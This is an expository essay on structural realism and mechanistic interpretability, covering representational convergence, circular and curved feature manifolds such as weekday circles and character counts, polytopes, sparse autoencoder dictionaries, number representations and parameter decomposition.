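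Their tests of distance are more informative. They weighted each shared neighbour or link by how closely its length matched in the two models, after putting both on a common scale. On the most lenient setting, the weight was the shorter length divided by the longer one, and the scores kept about 85% of their value. On a setting a hundred times stricter, a 10% mismatch reduced the weight almost to zero, and the scores kept less than 6%. The fall alone proves little, because a stricter setting lowers the scores by design, but the advantage of larger models also shrank, for neighbours and trees alike. This supports Gröger and colleagues' conclusion that as models improve, their neighbours converge more than their exact distances do. It also fits Lin and Kriegeskorte's suggestion that some differences in distance have no function.

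Distances still carry a good deal of shared information. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an experiment in which Dominik Schnaus and colleagues matched images to words without any example pairs. They looked for the pairing that made the relations among the images in a vision model most like the relations among the words in a language model. The resulting classifier was right about 51% of the time on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. Models can thus share a structure without becoming more alike as they improve, and Ramidi and Scharp treat sharing and convergence as separate claims.

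### Whose structure the models share

Huh and colleagues' reference to Plato suggests that the shared structure belongs to reality itself. Ramidi and Scharp reject this. The words for "dragon" in English and Portuguese have similar places among their neighbours, as do pictures of dragons, although there are no dragons for the models to discover. Huh and colleagues' theory also assumes that every text or picture is an observation of an event, but some are not. Ramidi and Scharp instead explain the shared structure by the way humans experience the world. Things that occur together in our experience tend to occur together in what we write and photograph, and models learn these patterns.

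*Reality and Practice*, another 2026 response, accepts both the evidence of convergence and the mathematics of kernels, but argues that neither requires Platonism. The mathematics compares representations only by their relations, and models converge on a statistic about what occurs together in the data. The paper's alternative draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. On this view, categories are useful ways of compressing experience, and their members have overlapping resemblances but need not share an essence. Images and language fit together because people use both in a common way of life constrained by physical conditions. If our practices change, the structure on which models converge will change too.

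This is a relational view of what models learn, but it is not structural realism about the world, because human activity partly produces the relations it describes. It is compatible with structural realism about the network, because a network trained on human practices has a definite set of distances and neighbours wherever the patterns in its data come from.

### One structure, several, or causes as the arbiter

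Convergence does not show which structure is the real one, because it tells us what networks have in common, while the epistemic and ontic theses concern what a single network represents. Worrall believed in the relations that survived from one theory of light to the next, and the same reasoning would favour neighbour relations, which survive best from one model to another. But a relation that only one network has may still be important to how that network works. Neighbours can also change without affecting the output, as they do when the square stretches.

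A more modest answer is that different questions call for different structures. Distances are appropriate for predicting which inputs a noisy system will confuse, but we should ignore stretching if we want to know what a linear readout could detect. Neighbours may be enough to recognise the same brain region in two people. This answer is compatible with realism because our interests determine only which question we ask. D is B's nearest neighbour in the stretched layer whatever anyone wants to know. The answer fits less well with the ontic thesis, because "only the structure exists" has no definite meaning if there are several structures. An ontic structural realist could include all of them, but would then need a reason to leave out a direction's relations to the neuron axes, which distances ignore.

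On the remaining answer, a relation's causal role determines whether it counts as structure. Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks using Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causation, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. RSA, CKA and neighbour scores all describe the activations that a set of inputs happens to produce, so they belong on the lowest rung and cannot establish that a network uses the relations they measure. Interventions can establish this, and can also show when a difference in distances has no effect on the output.

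Sutter and colleagues' theorem is the main obstacle, because interventions can support almost any conclusion if the maps are powerful enough. Researchers who allow only linear maps because they believe in linear encoding are assuming part of what the interventions were supposed to test. But the network can provide a reason for the restriction. Geiger and colleagues note that if a linear map can extract some information, a later part of the system can probably read it easily. A researcher could therefore allow only maps about as powerful as the network's next step. In the example with two hidden units, the output only copies unit 2, so a map that compares the two units does something the rest of the network never does.

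The same approach can settle when distances matter. If the next step is linear, new weights can compensate for stretching the square. But in a transformer's residual stream, the next step usually divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries. For A, B, C and D, this undoes the stretch, so the original weights still work. An input at (0.71, 0.71), halfway between A and B, would normally become (1, 1), but after stretching it becomes about (1.26, 0.63). No single set of weights restores the original scores for all five inputs. New weights can still compensate for a rotation, so the relations that this part of the network preserves are close to those that RSA and CKA measure. The causal test therefore supports metric structure here, but it would not before a purely linear step.

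## Curved families of features, polytopes and geometry within dictionaries

Distances and neighbours describe how a layer arranges its inputs, but features can also be related to one another. A dictionary might have one entry for Monday and another for Tuesday, but a list of separate entries doesn't record that Tuesday follows Monday, or that Monday comes again after Sunday. If a network's activations preserve that order, the list leaves out something the network may be using.

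### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a layer places the days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1. If Monday is day 0, then day k is at an angle of 2πk/7, and its coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle.

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
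| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first coordinate takes only four values, so a researcher who reads only that axis of the layer cannot tell Tuesday from Sunday, Wednesday from Saturday or Thursday from Friday. The second coordinate separates the days in each pair, so two directions identify all seven.

If we tilt the axis by about 13 degrees, each day gets a different score (0.97, 0.78, 0, −0.78, −0.97, −0.43 and 0.43, from Monday to Sunday). But the scores still distort the relations between the days. On the circle, consecutive days are always 0.87 apart. On the tilted axis, Monday is 0.19 from Tuesday, Tuesday is 0.78 from Wednesday, and the closest day to Saturday is Thursday. So although one direction can give every day a different score, no single direction can arrange the days in a loop.

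The circle is a simple feature manifold. One number, the angle, gives a day's position on it, but the circle spans two dimensions.

### Circles in language models

A representation that takes up two dimensions may combine simpler features rather than being a single two-dimensional feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. A representation of places might split into latitude and longitude, which could be independent. A representation of dog breeds might have a separate direction for each breed, with only one active at a time. A continuous circle can't be split in either way, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values, and both coordinates are nonzero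 almost everywhere on the circle.

Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features by grouping the entries of SAE dictionaries by cosine similarity and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, a small early language model, they found weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on a combined score for irreducibility. They also found circles of weekdays and months in the larger Mistral 7B.

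They then tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, so having them is not enough to answer the questions reliably. In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved the activation for the day or month in the question to another point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole layer's activation. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, and the answer depended on the point's angle.

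Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer with the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. These sums are hard to explain if the model adds six months by moving halfway around a circle of months, because 2 and 14 would be the same point on it.

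The two sets of results are compatible. Engels and colleagues' interventions show that the circle carries information about which day or month the question mentions, while Feucht and colleagues show that the sum itself does not depend on the circle. If causal role determines which relations count as structure, December's adjacency to January may count as structure at one stage of the computation and not at another.

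### A ring or seven spokes

A circle drawn through seven points includes many positions between the days, and it is not obvious that these represent anything. Whether they do affects whether the feature is irreducible, because a line can pass through two of seven separate points, and so contain two sevenths of the inputs, but can contain only a negligible share of a continuous circle. Engels and colleagues found that phrases like "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle represents continuous time. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also supports continuity, reporting that distances along such curves match distances between the resulting output distributions.

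Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested continuity in several ways, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved an activation in equal steps around the ring at layer 2 and measured how later layers and the output changed. Both changed little near each day and rapidly between days. The response was smoother when they intervened at layer 28, close to the output, as the earlier work had done.

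They also looked for something that the gaps between days might represent. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the time the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in the direction from "early" to "late", which lies outside the ring's plane, changed the prediction by between one and two hours.

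Uncertainty about the day did not fill the gaps either. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days. It moved inwards as the day became less certain, and was 21% to 27% closer to the centre when both days were equally likely than when the day was certain.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the geometry is more like seven spokes than a ring. Part of the stepwise response comes from the model's output weights for the names of days, and the researchers caution that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate a distinct state. But the results on time and uncertainty do not depend on sensitivity, and they are good evidence that this model does not use the gaps to represent time or uncertainty. Since there are only seven days, the results may not extend to continuous quantities such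 as temperature.

The spokes are a problem for the view that the weekday circle is evidence against lists of directions. Each spoke is a direction from the centre, and the distance along it reflects how strongly the sentence favours that day. This is close to how an ordinary feature works under the linear representation hypothesis. A list of seven directions would then describe the days well, though it would leave out the order of the spokes.

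### Counting characters along a curve

Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku provides a better example of a continuous manifold. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how it predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives a series of tokens, not a page, so it has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and compute whether the next word will fit.

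When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. It took six dimensions to account for 95% of their variation, even though a linear probe predicted the count from the activations with an R² of 0.985. Ten dictionary entries covered the curve. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two were active at once, and their relative strengths gave a position between them.

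Interventions showed that the model uses this part of its activation space. Removing the six dimensions harmed predictions of line breaks much more than it harmed other predictions. In one prompt, replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

The curvature helps the model compare the count with the line width. Some attention heads, which are parts of the network that look back at earlier text, rotate one curve relative to the other before comparing them by a dot product. In a simplified version, each count i is at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle, and each width w is at 2w degrees. If a head rotates the counts forward by 10 degrees, the dot product of a count and a width is

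cos(2w − 2i − 10),

with the angle in degrees. This is largest when w − i = 5, so the head responds most strongly when five characters remain, whatever the width. If counts and widths lay along a single line, the head could only multiply them together. The product would keep rising as the line filled up and would not peak near the end. A list that gives only the range of each entry leaves out the geometry that makes the rotation work.

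Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless regard the entries and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, which can both be correct. The curve is simpler, and they call the added complexity of stopping at the entries a "complexity tax". The entries were essential to finding the curve, since an earlier attempt without them had failed. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges, although some entries split further according to the line width. This is some evidence that the SAE's division of the curve is not merely arbitrary.

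*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* links the formation of such a curve to its use in a small transformer trained to predict line breaks at one fixed width. Early in training, removing the dimensions that later hold the character count had no effect. As the curve formed, removing them did more and more harm.

### Moving along a curve or across it

If a representation is curved, a straight path between two points on it leaves the curve. When the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. The shorter path along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

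In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, the interpretability company Goodfire demonstrates the difference with a small model it trained on pictures from "mountain car", a standard simulation of a car in a valley. The model predicted the next picture from the current state and a push to the left or right. Its activations for different positions of the car formed a curve, with nearby positions close together.

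Goodfire's researchers fitted a smooth curve to these activations and moved an activation along it. The car in the predicted picture moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved the activation in a straight line between two points on the curve, the pictures became garbled along the way. Some straight paths also crossed another part of the curve, and the car jumped to the position corresponding to that part.

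The page does not report how often each result occurred, and the model was trained on a single simple environment. The demonstration is still convincing because the same change in position succeeded by one path and failed by the other. This counts against the idea that the model represents the car's position as the strength of a single direction. But every point on the curve is still a weighted sum of fixed directions, so the experiment does not rule out describing the curve with a larger set of directions.

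### Polytopes

The garbled pictures suggest that the effect of moving in a given direction depends on the starting point in activation space. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) based an earlier alternative to lists of directions on this dependence.

Their approach applies most directly to networks with ReLU neurons, each of which is off when its input is negative and on when it is positive. Suppose two neurons take an activation (a, b) and compute max(a, 0) and max(b − 1, 0). The lines a = 0 and b = 1 divide the plane into four regions, according to which neurons are on. Within each region, the layer computes a single affine map. For example, when both neurons are on, (a, b) becomes (a, b − 1).

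The activations (0.5, 0.5) and (2, 2) have the same direction but different lengths. The neurons turn the first into (0.5, 0), because only the first neuron is on, and the second into (2, 1), because both are on. These outputs point in different directions, which would be unexpected if length were only the strength of a feature. Something similar happens in real networks. When Black and colleagues scaled up an image classifier's activations for a picture of a cougar, the classifier labelled the picture a cheetah.

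With more neurons, the regions become polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that all inputs that turn on the same neurons form a single convex polytope. Black and colleagues call the pattern of on and off neurons, written as ones and zeros, a spline code. A thousand neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ codes, though trained networks produce far fewer. Neighbouring polytopes differ in only one neuron, so they usually transform activations in similar ways. Black and colleagues therefore proposed that a feature might be a group of nearby polytopes.

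They tested three predictions, with mixed results:

- They expected small regions of activation space to have a single meaning even where neurons and directions have several. Most clusters of spline codes did have one recognisable meaning, but so did most directions found by a standard method, so this result does not favour polytopes over directions.
- They expected more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. In a trained image classifier, the density of boundaries was slightly higher between classes, and the difference grew in later layers. An untrained network did not show this difference.
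- They expected the predicted class to change where scaling an activation took it across many boundaries. Instead, the boundaries were densest about halfway between the activation and the origin, and many changes of class happened farther out, where boundaries were sparse.

Black and colleagues were unsure whether polytopes were worth the added complexity, and had no way to use them to break a network's representations into parts we could understand separately. Within one polytope, their account matches the description by directions exactly, so polytopes mainly show where that description is valid.

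Polytopes are still relevant to structural realism because the weights of later neurons, not researchers, determine their boundaries. A polytope is therefore a set of activations that the rest of the network treats the same way. A structural realist who counts causal relations as structure could welcome this. But each polytope is also a definite region with its own code, so moving from directions to polytopes replaces one kind of individual with another.

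### Which dictionary entries belong together

Manifolds also affect how to read an SAE dictionary, because several entries may describe one manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, start from a generalisation of the linear representation hypothesis that they call an additive mixture of manifolds. Each activation x is a sum

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ),

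where the sum runs over the few manifolds active on that input, mᵢ is a position on manifold i, and fᵢ places that position in activation space. An input about a warm Tuesday might combine a point on a weekday circle with a point on a temperature curve. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this reduces to the usual sum of feature directions.

An SAE could represent the weekday circle in three ways. The first, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, uses a small fixed set of entries that spans the circle's plane and represents all seven days, such as the two coordinate axes in the table of weekdays. In shattering, different entries cover different parts of the manifold, for example one entry for each day. In dilution, many overlapping entries cover each part, so the SAE uses far more entries than the manifold has dimensions. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling.

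A theorem gives conditions under which good reconstruction guarantees capture. One is that the cosine between any two dictionary entries must be less than 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value, where k is the number of dimensions the manifold takes up. For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3. Two perpendicular axes meet this condition, but one entry for each day of the week does not, since the cosine between Monday and Thursday is −0.90. The theorem also applies to an idealised method that allows negative coefficients. SAE coefficients usually cannot be negative, and without negative coefficients a circle centred on the origin needs at least three entries.

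To see which outcome SAEs produce, Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark of 48 known manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, with six versions each of eight shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each data point combined four manifolds. SAEs with 512 entries came closest to capture when they used about 4 entries per data point. They shattered the manifolds when they used fewer and diluted them when they used many more. Four of these manifolds would usually take up about ten dimensions, so even the best of these SAEs, with about 4 entries per data point, can't have captured every manifold completely.

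In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, five types of SAE mostly produced dilution. Reconstructing a manifold well took many more entries than the manifold had dimensions. Among the entries for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so became active once a decade, while others responded to the decade. No single entry showed that the years formed one continuous curve.

It is therefore useful to work out which entries belong together. Engels and colleagues had grouped entries that point in similar directions. This can work for shattered manifolds, where neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62 and link up in a chain. It fails for capture, because the two axes of a circle can be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which entries are active together, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if entry i is active and −1 if it is not.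 The model gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of entries. The number hᵢ accounts for how often entry i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if entries i and j tend to be active together, and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other entries. Capture produces positive couplings and shattering produces negative ones, so strong couplings of either sign suggest that entries belong to the same manifold. Dilution produces a mixture of both.

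On the benchmark, the couplings recovered the groups of entries for the known manifolds. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine entries, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the three groups most clearly, while cosine similarity did not. Nine entries is a small test, but without being told what to look for, the method also found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement error in science. Bhalla and colleagues still call the method a workaround, because entries that respond to several things blur the groups.

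Curvature may also limit how well a dictionary can reconstruct activations. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) analysed 844 SAEs from every layer of two Gemma 2 language models. In the larger model, one measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in how quickly reconstruction error fell as dictionaries grew. Curvature and the number of dimensions tend to rise together in real layers, so the researchers also trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds that varied the two separately. The number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly larger dictionaries reduced the error. Curvature was the better predictor of the error that remained with the largest dictionary, which was almost zero for flat manifolds.

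The tangent line to the circle at Monday is about 0.005 away from a point 0.1 radians along the circle and about 0.02 away from a point 0.2 radians along, so doubling the distance quadruples the error. The plane of the circle contains every point on it, so using the whole plane leaves no error. Curvature is a problem only when sparsity limits leave an SAE with too few active entries to span the space that the manifold occupies, so the problem is specific to sparse lists rather than general to directions.

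### Larger units or no units

Defenders of the linear account can accept nearly all of this evidence. A circle lies in a plane, so the coefficients of two directions that span the plane specify every point on the circle. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense and object only to the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. Goodfire similarly notes that some definitions of "linear" allow curved geometry.

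The drawback of this reply is that the choice of a pair of directions is as arbitrary as it was for Paris, Rome and banana, unless something in the network favours one pair. This gives a little support to the "no individuals" version of the ontic view, but only within the plane. It can still be a fact that the network represents weekdays in this plane and months in another. If the spokes are real, some directions within the plane are special too.

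A manifold is also an individual that researchers can list. Bhalla and colleagues number the manifolds in their formula, as one would number dictionary entries, and argue that geometric objects should be basic units of interpretation. Engels and colleagues describe the circles as "the fundamental unit of computation" in some tasks. A catalogue could have one entry for the weekday circle and another for the character-count curve. An irreducible manifold comes close to the traditional definition of a feature as something that cannot be broken down further. The evidence therefore supports larger units but is far from showing that there are no units.

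An ontic structural realist might answer that a manifold consists only of relations among its points. This is plausible for the points, since the distances among seven days evenly spaced around a circle are compatible with 14 ways of assigning the day names. The answer fits the moderate version of ontic structural realism, on which objects exist but have only relational properties. It does not help the eliminative version, because the weekday circle and the character-count curve would still be two distinct objects.

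To support the eliminative version, researchers would have to find that the division into manifolds is itself arbitrary. For example, one catalogue could represent years with a single helix, while another could use a loop for the last digit and a separate curve for the decade. If both reconstructed the activations equally well and were equally simple, and no intervention favoured either, it would be reasonable to say that there is no fact about how many features the network has for representing years.

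Some existing results point the other way. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the main direction for clock time was at 88 degrees to the plane of the weekdays, and moving around the weekday ring hardly affected the predicted hour. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the space left on a line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. We would expect both results if each of these were a separate unit. On the other hand, Engels and colleagues had to make their definition of irreducibility a matter of degree to apply it to real models, and they admit that the degree may be subjective. Their test also relies only on statistics, so it can't show whether the network itself uses a manifold as one unit. An experiment on the years could show this by changing the last digit while holding the decade fixed, and checking whether later layers respond to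 the digit and the decade separately or only to the year as a whole.

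## Whether structure survives a change of interpretability method

Circles and curves are one of several kinds of unit researchers have used to describe what networks represent. Barez and colleagues trace some of the history. In 2015 and 2016, researchers inspected single neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Work on probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from activations, flourished between 2016 and 2019. By mid-2024, sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Since then, some researchers have turned to manifolds and others to parameter components, which are parts of a network's weights.

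Worrall's argument for structural realism starts from a similar record of entities being posited and later abandoned. It also requires some relations to survive the change of theory, as Fresnel's equations did in Maxwell's theory. A structural realist about networks would likewise claim that some relations carry over each time a new unit replaces the last, so we should believe in the relations and not the units.

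This argument is a reconstruction, although parts of it have been published. Culcu cites Worrall's contrast between lasting structure and abandoned entities as background for classifying views of representation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* adapts the no-miracles argument to argue that the entities in a good explanation of a network are real. A follower of Worrall would agree that the success of such explanations is no miracle, but would attribute it to the relations they describe rather than to the entities.

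### What a fair test needs

The replacement of phlogiston by oxygen is a good model for a test. Phlogiston theorists held that burning, breathing and the calcination of metals are the same kind of process, and that smelting ore is the reverse. Lavoisier's chemistry dropped phlogiston but kept this classification, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The case works as a model because the classification was an explicit part of the old theory, chemists gave up phlogiston, and the new theory could have grouped the processes differently.

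Even in this case, philosophers chose the classification as the important structure after they knew it had survived. Interpretability researchers can avoid this by naming a relation before they try a new method. They should also check whether anyone has given up the old units, and whether the new method could have failed to preserve the relation.

### Agreement that could not have failed

SAEs show why it matters whether structure could have failed to survive. If every reconstruction lies within a distance ε of the original activation, the distance between two reconstructions differs from the distance between their originals by at most 2ε. In the invented layer, Paris and Rome are 1.4 apart, so an SAE that reconstructs each to within 0.1 must put them between 1.2 and 1.6 apart, whatever its dictionary contains.

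Two accurate SAEs will therefore preserve the same distances between activations even if their dictionaries have no entries in common. Bhalla and colleagues likewise write that SAEs with good reconstruction must preserve the geometry, and that the real issue is whether they organise it usefully. This agreement doesn't support Worrall's argument, because it would occur whatever the network was like. Worrall also claimed that more than the empirical content of Fresnel's theory had survived, whereas a new dictionary that preserves the distances between activations has preserved only the data that an SAE has to fit.

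The coefficients alone do not preserve the original distances. In the dictionary with separate entries for Paris, Rome and banana, each input has a coefficient of 5 on its own entry and 0 on the others. Any two of these lists are √50, or about 7.1, apart, so Paris is no closer to Rome than to banana. To recover the original distances, we also need the angles between the entries. The entries for Paris and Rome have a cosine of 0.96, so the squared distance between the two inputs is 25 + 25 − 2 × 25 × 0.96 = 2. It would therefore be informative if inputs compared by their coefficients alone had the same neighbours in two dictionaries.

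Physics has a milder version of this problem. Niels Bohr required quantum models to reduce to classical ones for large numbers of particles, so physicists partly designed the continuity between the two. But they might have found that no successful theory met this requirement, whereas an accurate SAE must preserve distances.

### Numbers on a line, a circle and a helix

Numbers are a good test case because researchers have used several methods to describe how neural networks represent them, and the relations among numbers are known in advance.

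The simplest account places numbers along a line. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) trains linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of a number from a model's activations. The unit in this account is a single direction, and the relations are order and ratio. The step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 40 to 80 because both double the number. However, the paper uses logarithms for numerical stability, so the ratios partly reflect the method.

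An account based on circles had appeared a year earlier. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Their sum, 450 degrees, is the same position as 90 degrees, which is 3. The transformers represented numbers by a few Fourier components, which are waves of different periods, and combined them using identities such as

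cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

The circle account drops the line, since 11 is next to 0 on a clock. It keeps most of the relations between neighbouring numbers and adds that moving forward by a given number is the same rotation from any starting point. But these networks were trained for a different task from language models, so the circle did not replace the line as a theory of the same thing.

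Research on modular addition also provided a closer parallel to a change of theory. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks use a method they called the Pizza instead of the Clock described above. These networks average the two points. The average of 7 and 8 lies at 225 degrees, and doubling this angle gives 3, as before. The average of opposite hours such as 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, which has no angle, so the network needs circles with other periods for such pairs.

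McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of one algorithm. In each, a neuron is active only for answers that lie close together on its circle, and combining several neurons narrows down the answer. Similarly, a number below 91 must be 10 if it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. They leave out the details of how a network combines the angles and keep the circles and their periods, which are relational. But they also keep the neurons, each with its own period.

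In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) then combined the line and the circles in three language models. They modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, where the weights are a itself and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T, for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a generalised helix. For example, if the line advances by 0.1 per unit and is perpendicular to a circle of period 10 and radius 1, then 3 is 1 away from 13 but about 2.1 away from 8, whereas a line alone would put 3 closer to 8.

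To test the helix, they ran a model on one problem and replaced the activation for a number with a fitted version of the activation from another problem. They measured how much this raised the logit for the second problem's answer. The table gives the largest effect at any layer.

| What they inserted | a + b | a × 1.5 | a ÷ 5, rounded down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The full activation | 8.34 | 7.86 | 5.48 |
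| Principal components | 6.13 | 6.65 | 5.24 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 5.16 | 4.55 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 4.85 | 4.25 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 4.84 | 4.55 |

Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most, and this comparison used as many of them as the helix has terms. The helix did better than the principal components for addition but worse for multiplication and division, so models probably use some further structure for those tasks. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order, inserting it had no causal effect, which shows that a fitted helix can fail altogether.

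The helix preserves the rotations of the circular account, but less of the linear account than it appears to. Its linear component is linear in a rather than in the logarithm of a, so the step from 10 to 20 is now as long as the step from 40 to 50, and only the order survives from the relations that the probes described. The linear component also matters little for addition, since removing it lowers the effect only from 7.21 to 6.83. This is unsurprising, because the circle of period 100 already gives every number from 0 to 99 its own position.

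Later work showed that one of the surviving relations was nearly worthless as evidence. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for Fourier spikes (unusually strong periodic components) in how models represent numbers as input. They found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, but also in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involves no model.

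A stricter test is whether a linear classifier can read a number's last digit from its representation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85, but an LSTM, an older kind of network, scored around 0 despite its larger spike at period 10. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping each number as common as before, the transformer kept its spikes but its score also fell to chance. A spike shows only that the average representations for different last digits differ, and the groups can still overlap if numbers with the same last digit are widely scattered.

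The linear account still has support. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), linear probes for a number's logarithm explain more than 99.8% of the variation on artificial prompts, but only 51% for numbers in scientific papers. The two accounts may describe different computations. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Tianyi Zhou and colleagues, who found that MLP layers use low-frequency waves to approximate the size of an answer, while attention layers use high-frequency waves for modular arithmetic.

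### Comparing dictionaries across models

Comparing dictionaries from different models is a harder test of agreement, because an SAE for one model does not have to reconstruct the activations of another. In 2024 Michael Lan and colleagues paired dictionary entries from different language models by how strongly their activations correlated on the same text. Entries from two models may point in unrelated directions, so they used RSA and a related method to test whether entries that are close together in one dictionary have counterparts that are close together in the other. They found significant similarities.

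This is better evidence for shared structure than finding that two SAEs agree on one model, since entries that are active on the same text need not have the same angles between them. But it may only reflect the similarity of the models, because rotating a dictionary along with the activations doesn't change its angles. The experiment also applied one method to several models, whereas Worrall's argument depends on relations that survive a change of method.

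Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, made a similar comparison without dictionaries. They applied RSA to the input representations of eight language models and found that every pair of models had a higher similarity score for numbers than for a random sample of other tokens. The same 63 frequencies were also the strongest in all eight models. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that some of this similarity may come from how often different numbers appear in text.

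Štefánik and colleagues' probes are harder to explain that way. A probe built from sine waves could usually identify a number from a model's activations with over 90% accuracy, though it had not seen that number in training. In a small Llama model, probes trained on one layer also worked on most others, apart from the first and last. The waves therefore carry precise information about the number, and most layers arrange it in much the same way.

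### From activations to weights

Parameter decomposition is a bigger change of method, because it divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. In May 2026 Goodfire published a version called VPD, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts, called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₘvₘᵀ.

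Each subcomponent multiplies the incoming activation x by uvᵀ, which gives (v · x)u. It measures how far x extends along a "read" direction v and adds that much of a "write" direction u to the output. If v were (0.6, 0.8) in the invented layer, the subcomponent would write 5u for Paris, 4.8u for Rome and nothing for banana.

As with SAEs, many different sums give the same matrix. VPD chooses among them by training for a sum in which each input needs as few subcomponents as possible and removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, doesn't change the output. During training, an adversary searches for removals that do change it.

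Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. The number in use hardly changed when they halved the number allowed or raised it up to fourfold, but for transcoders the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number allowed. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP block's output from its input through a sparse list of features.

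Like the activation-based accounts, VPD uses directions, but it joins them in pairs. Each subcomponent in effect links a direction that a layer reads to one that it writes. In one experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues changed only the write direction of a subcomponent that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)". The model then tended to complete them as surprised faces. Of these methods, VPD comes closest to treating relations as the units, although its links still have directions as relata.

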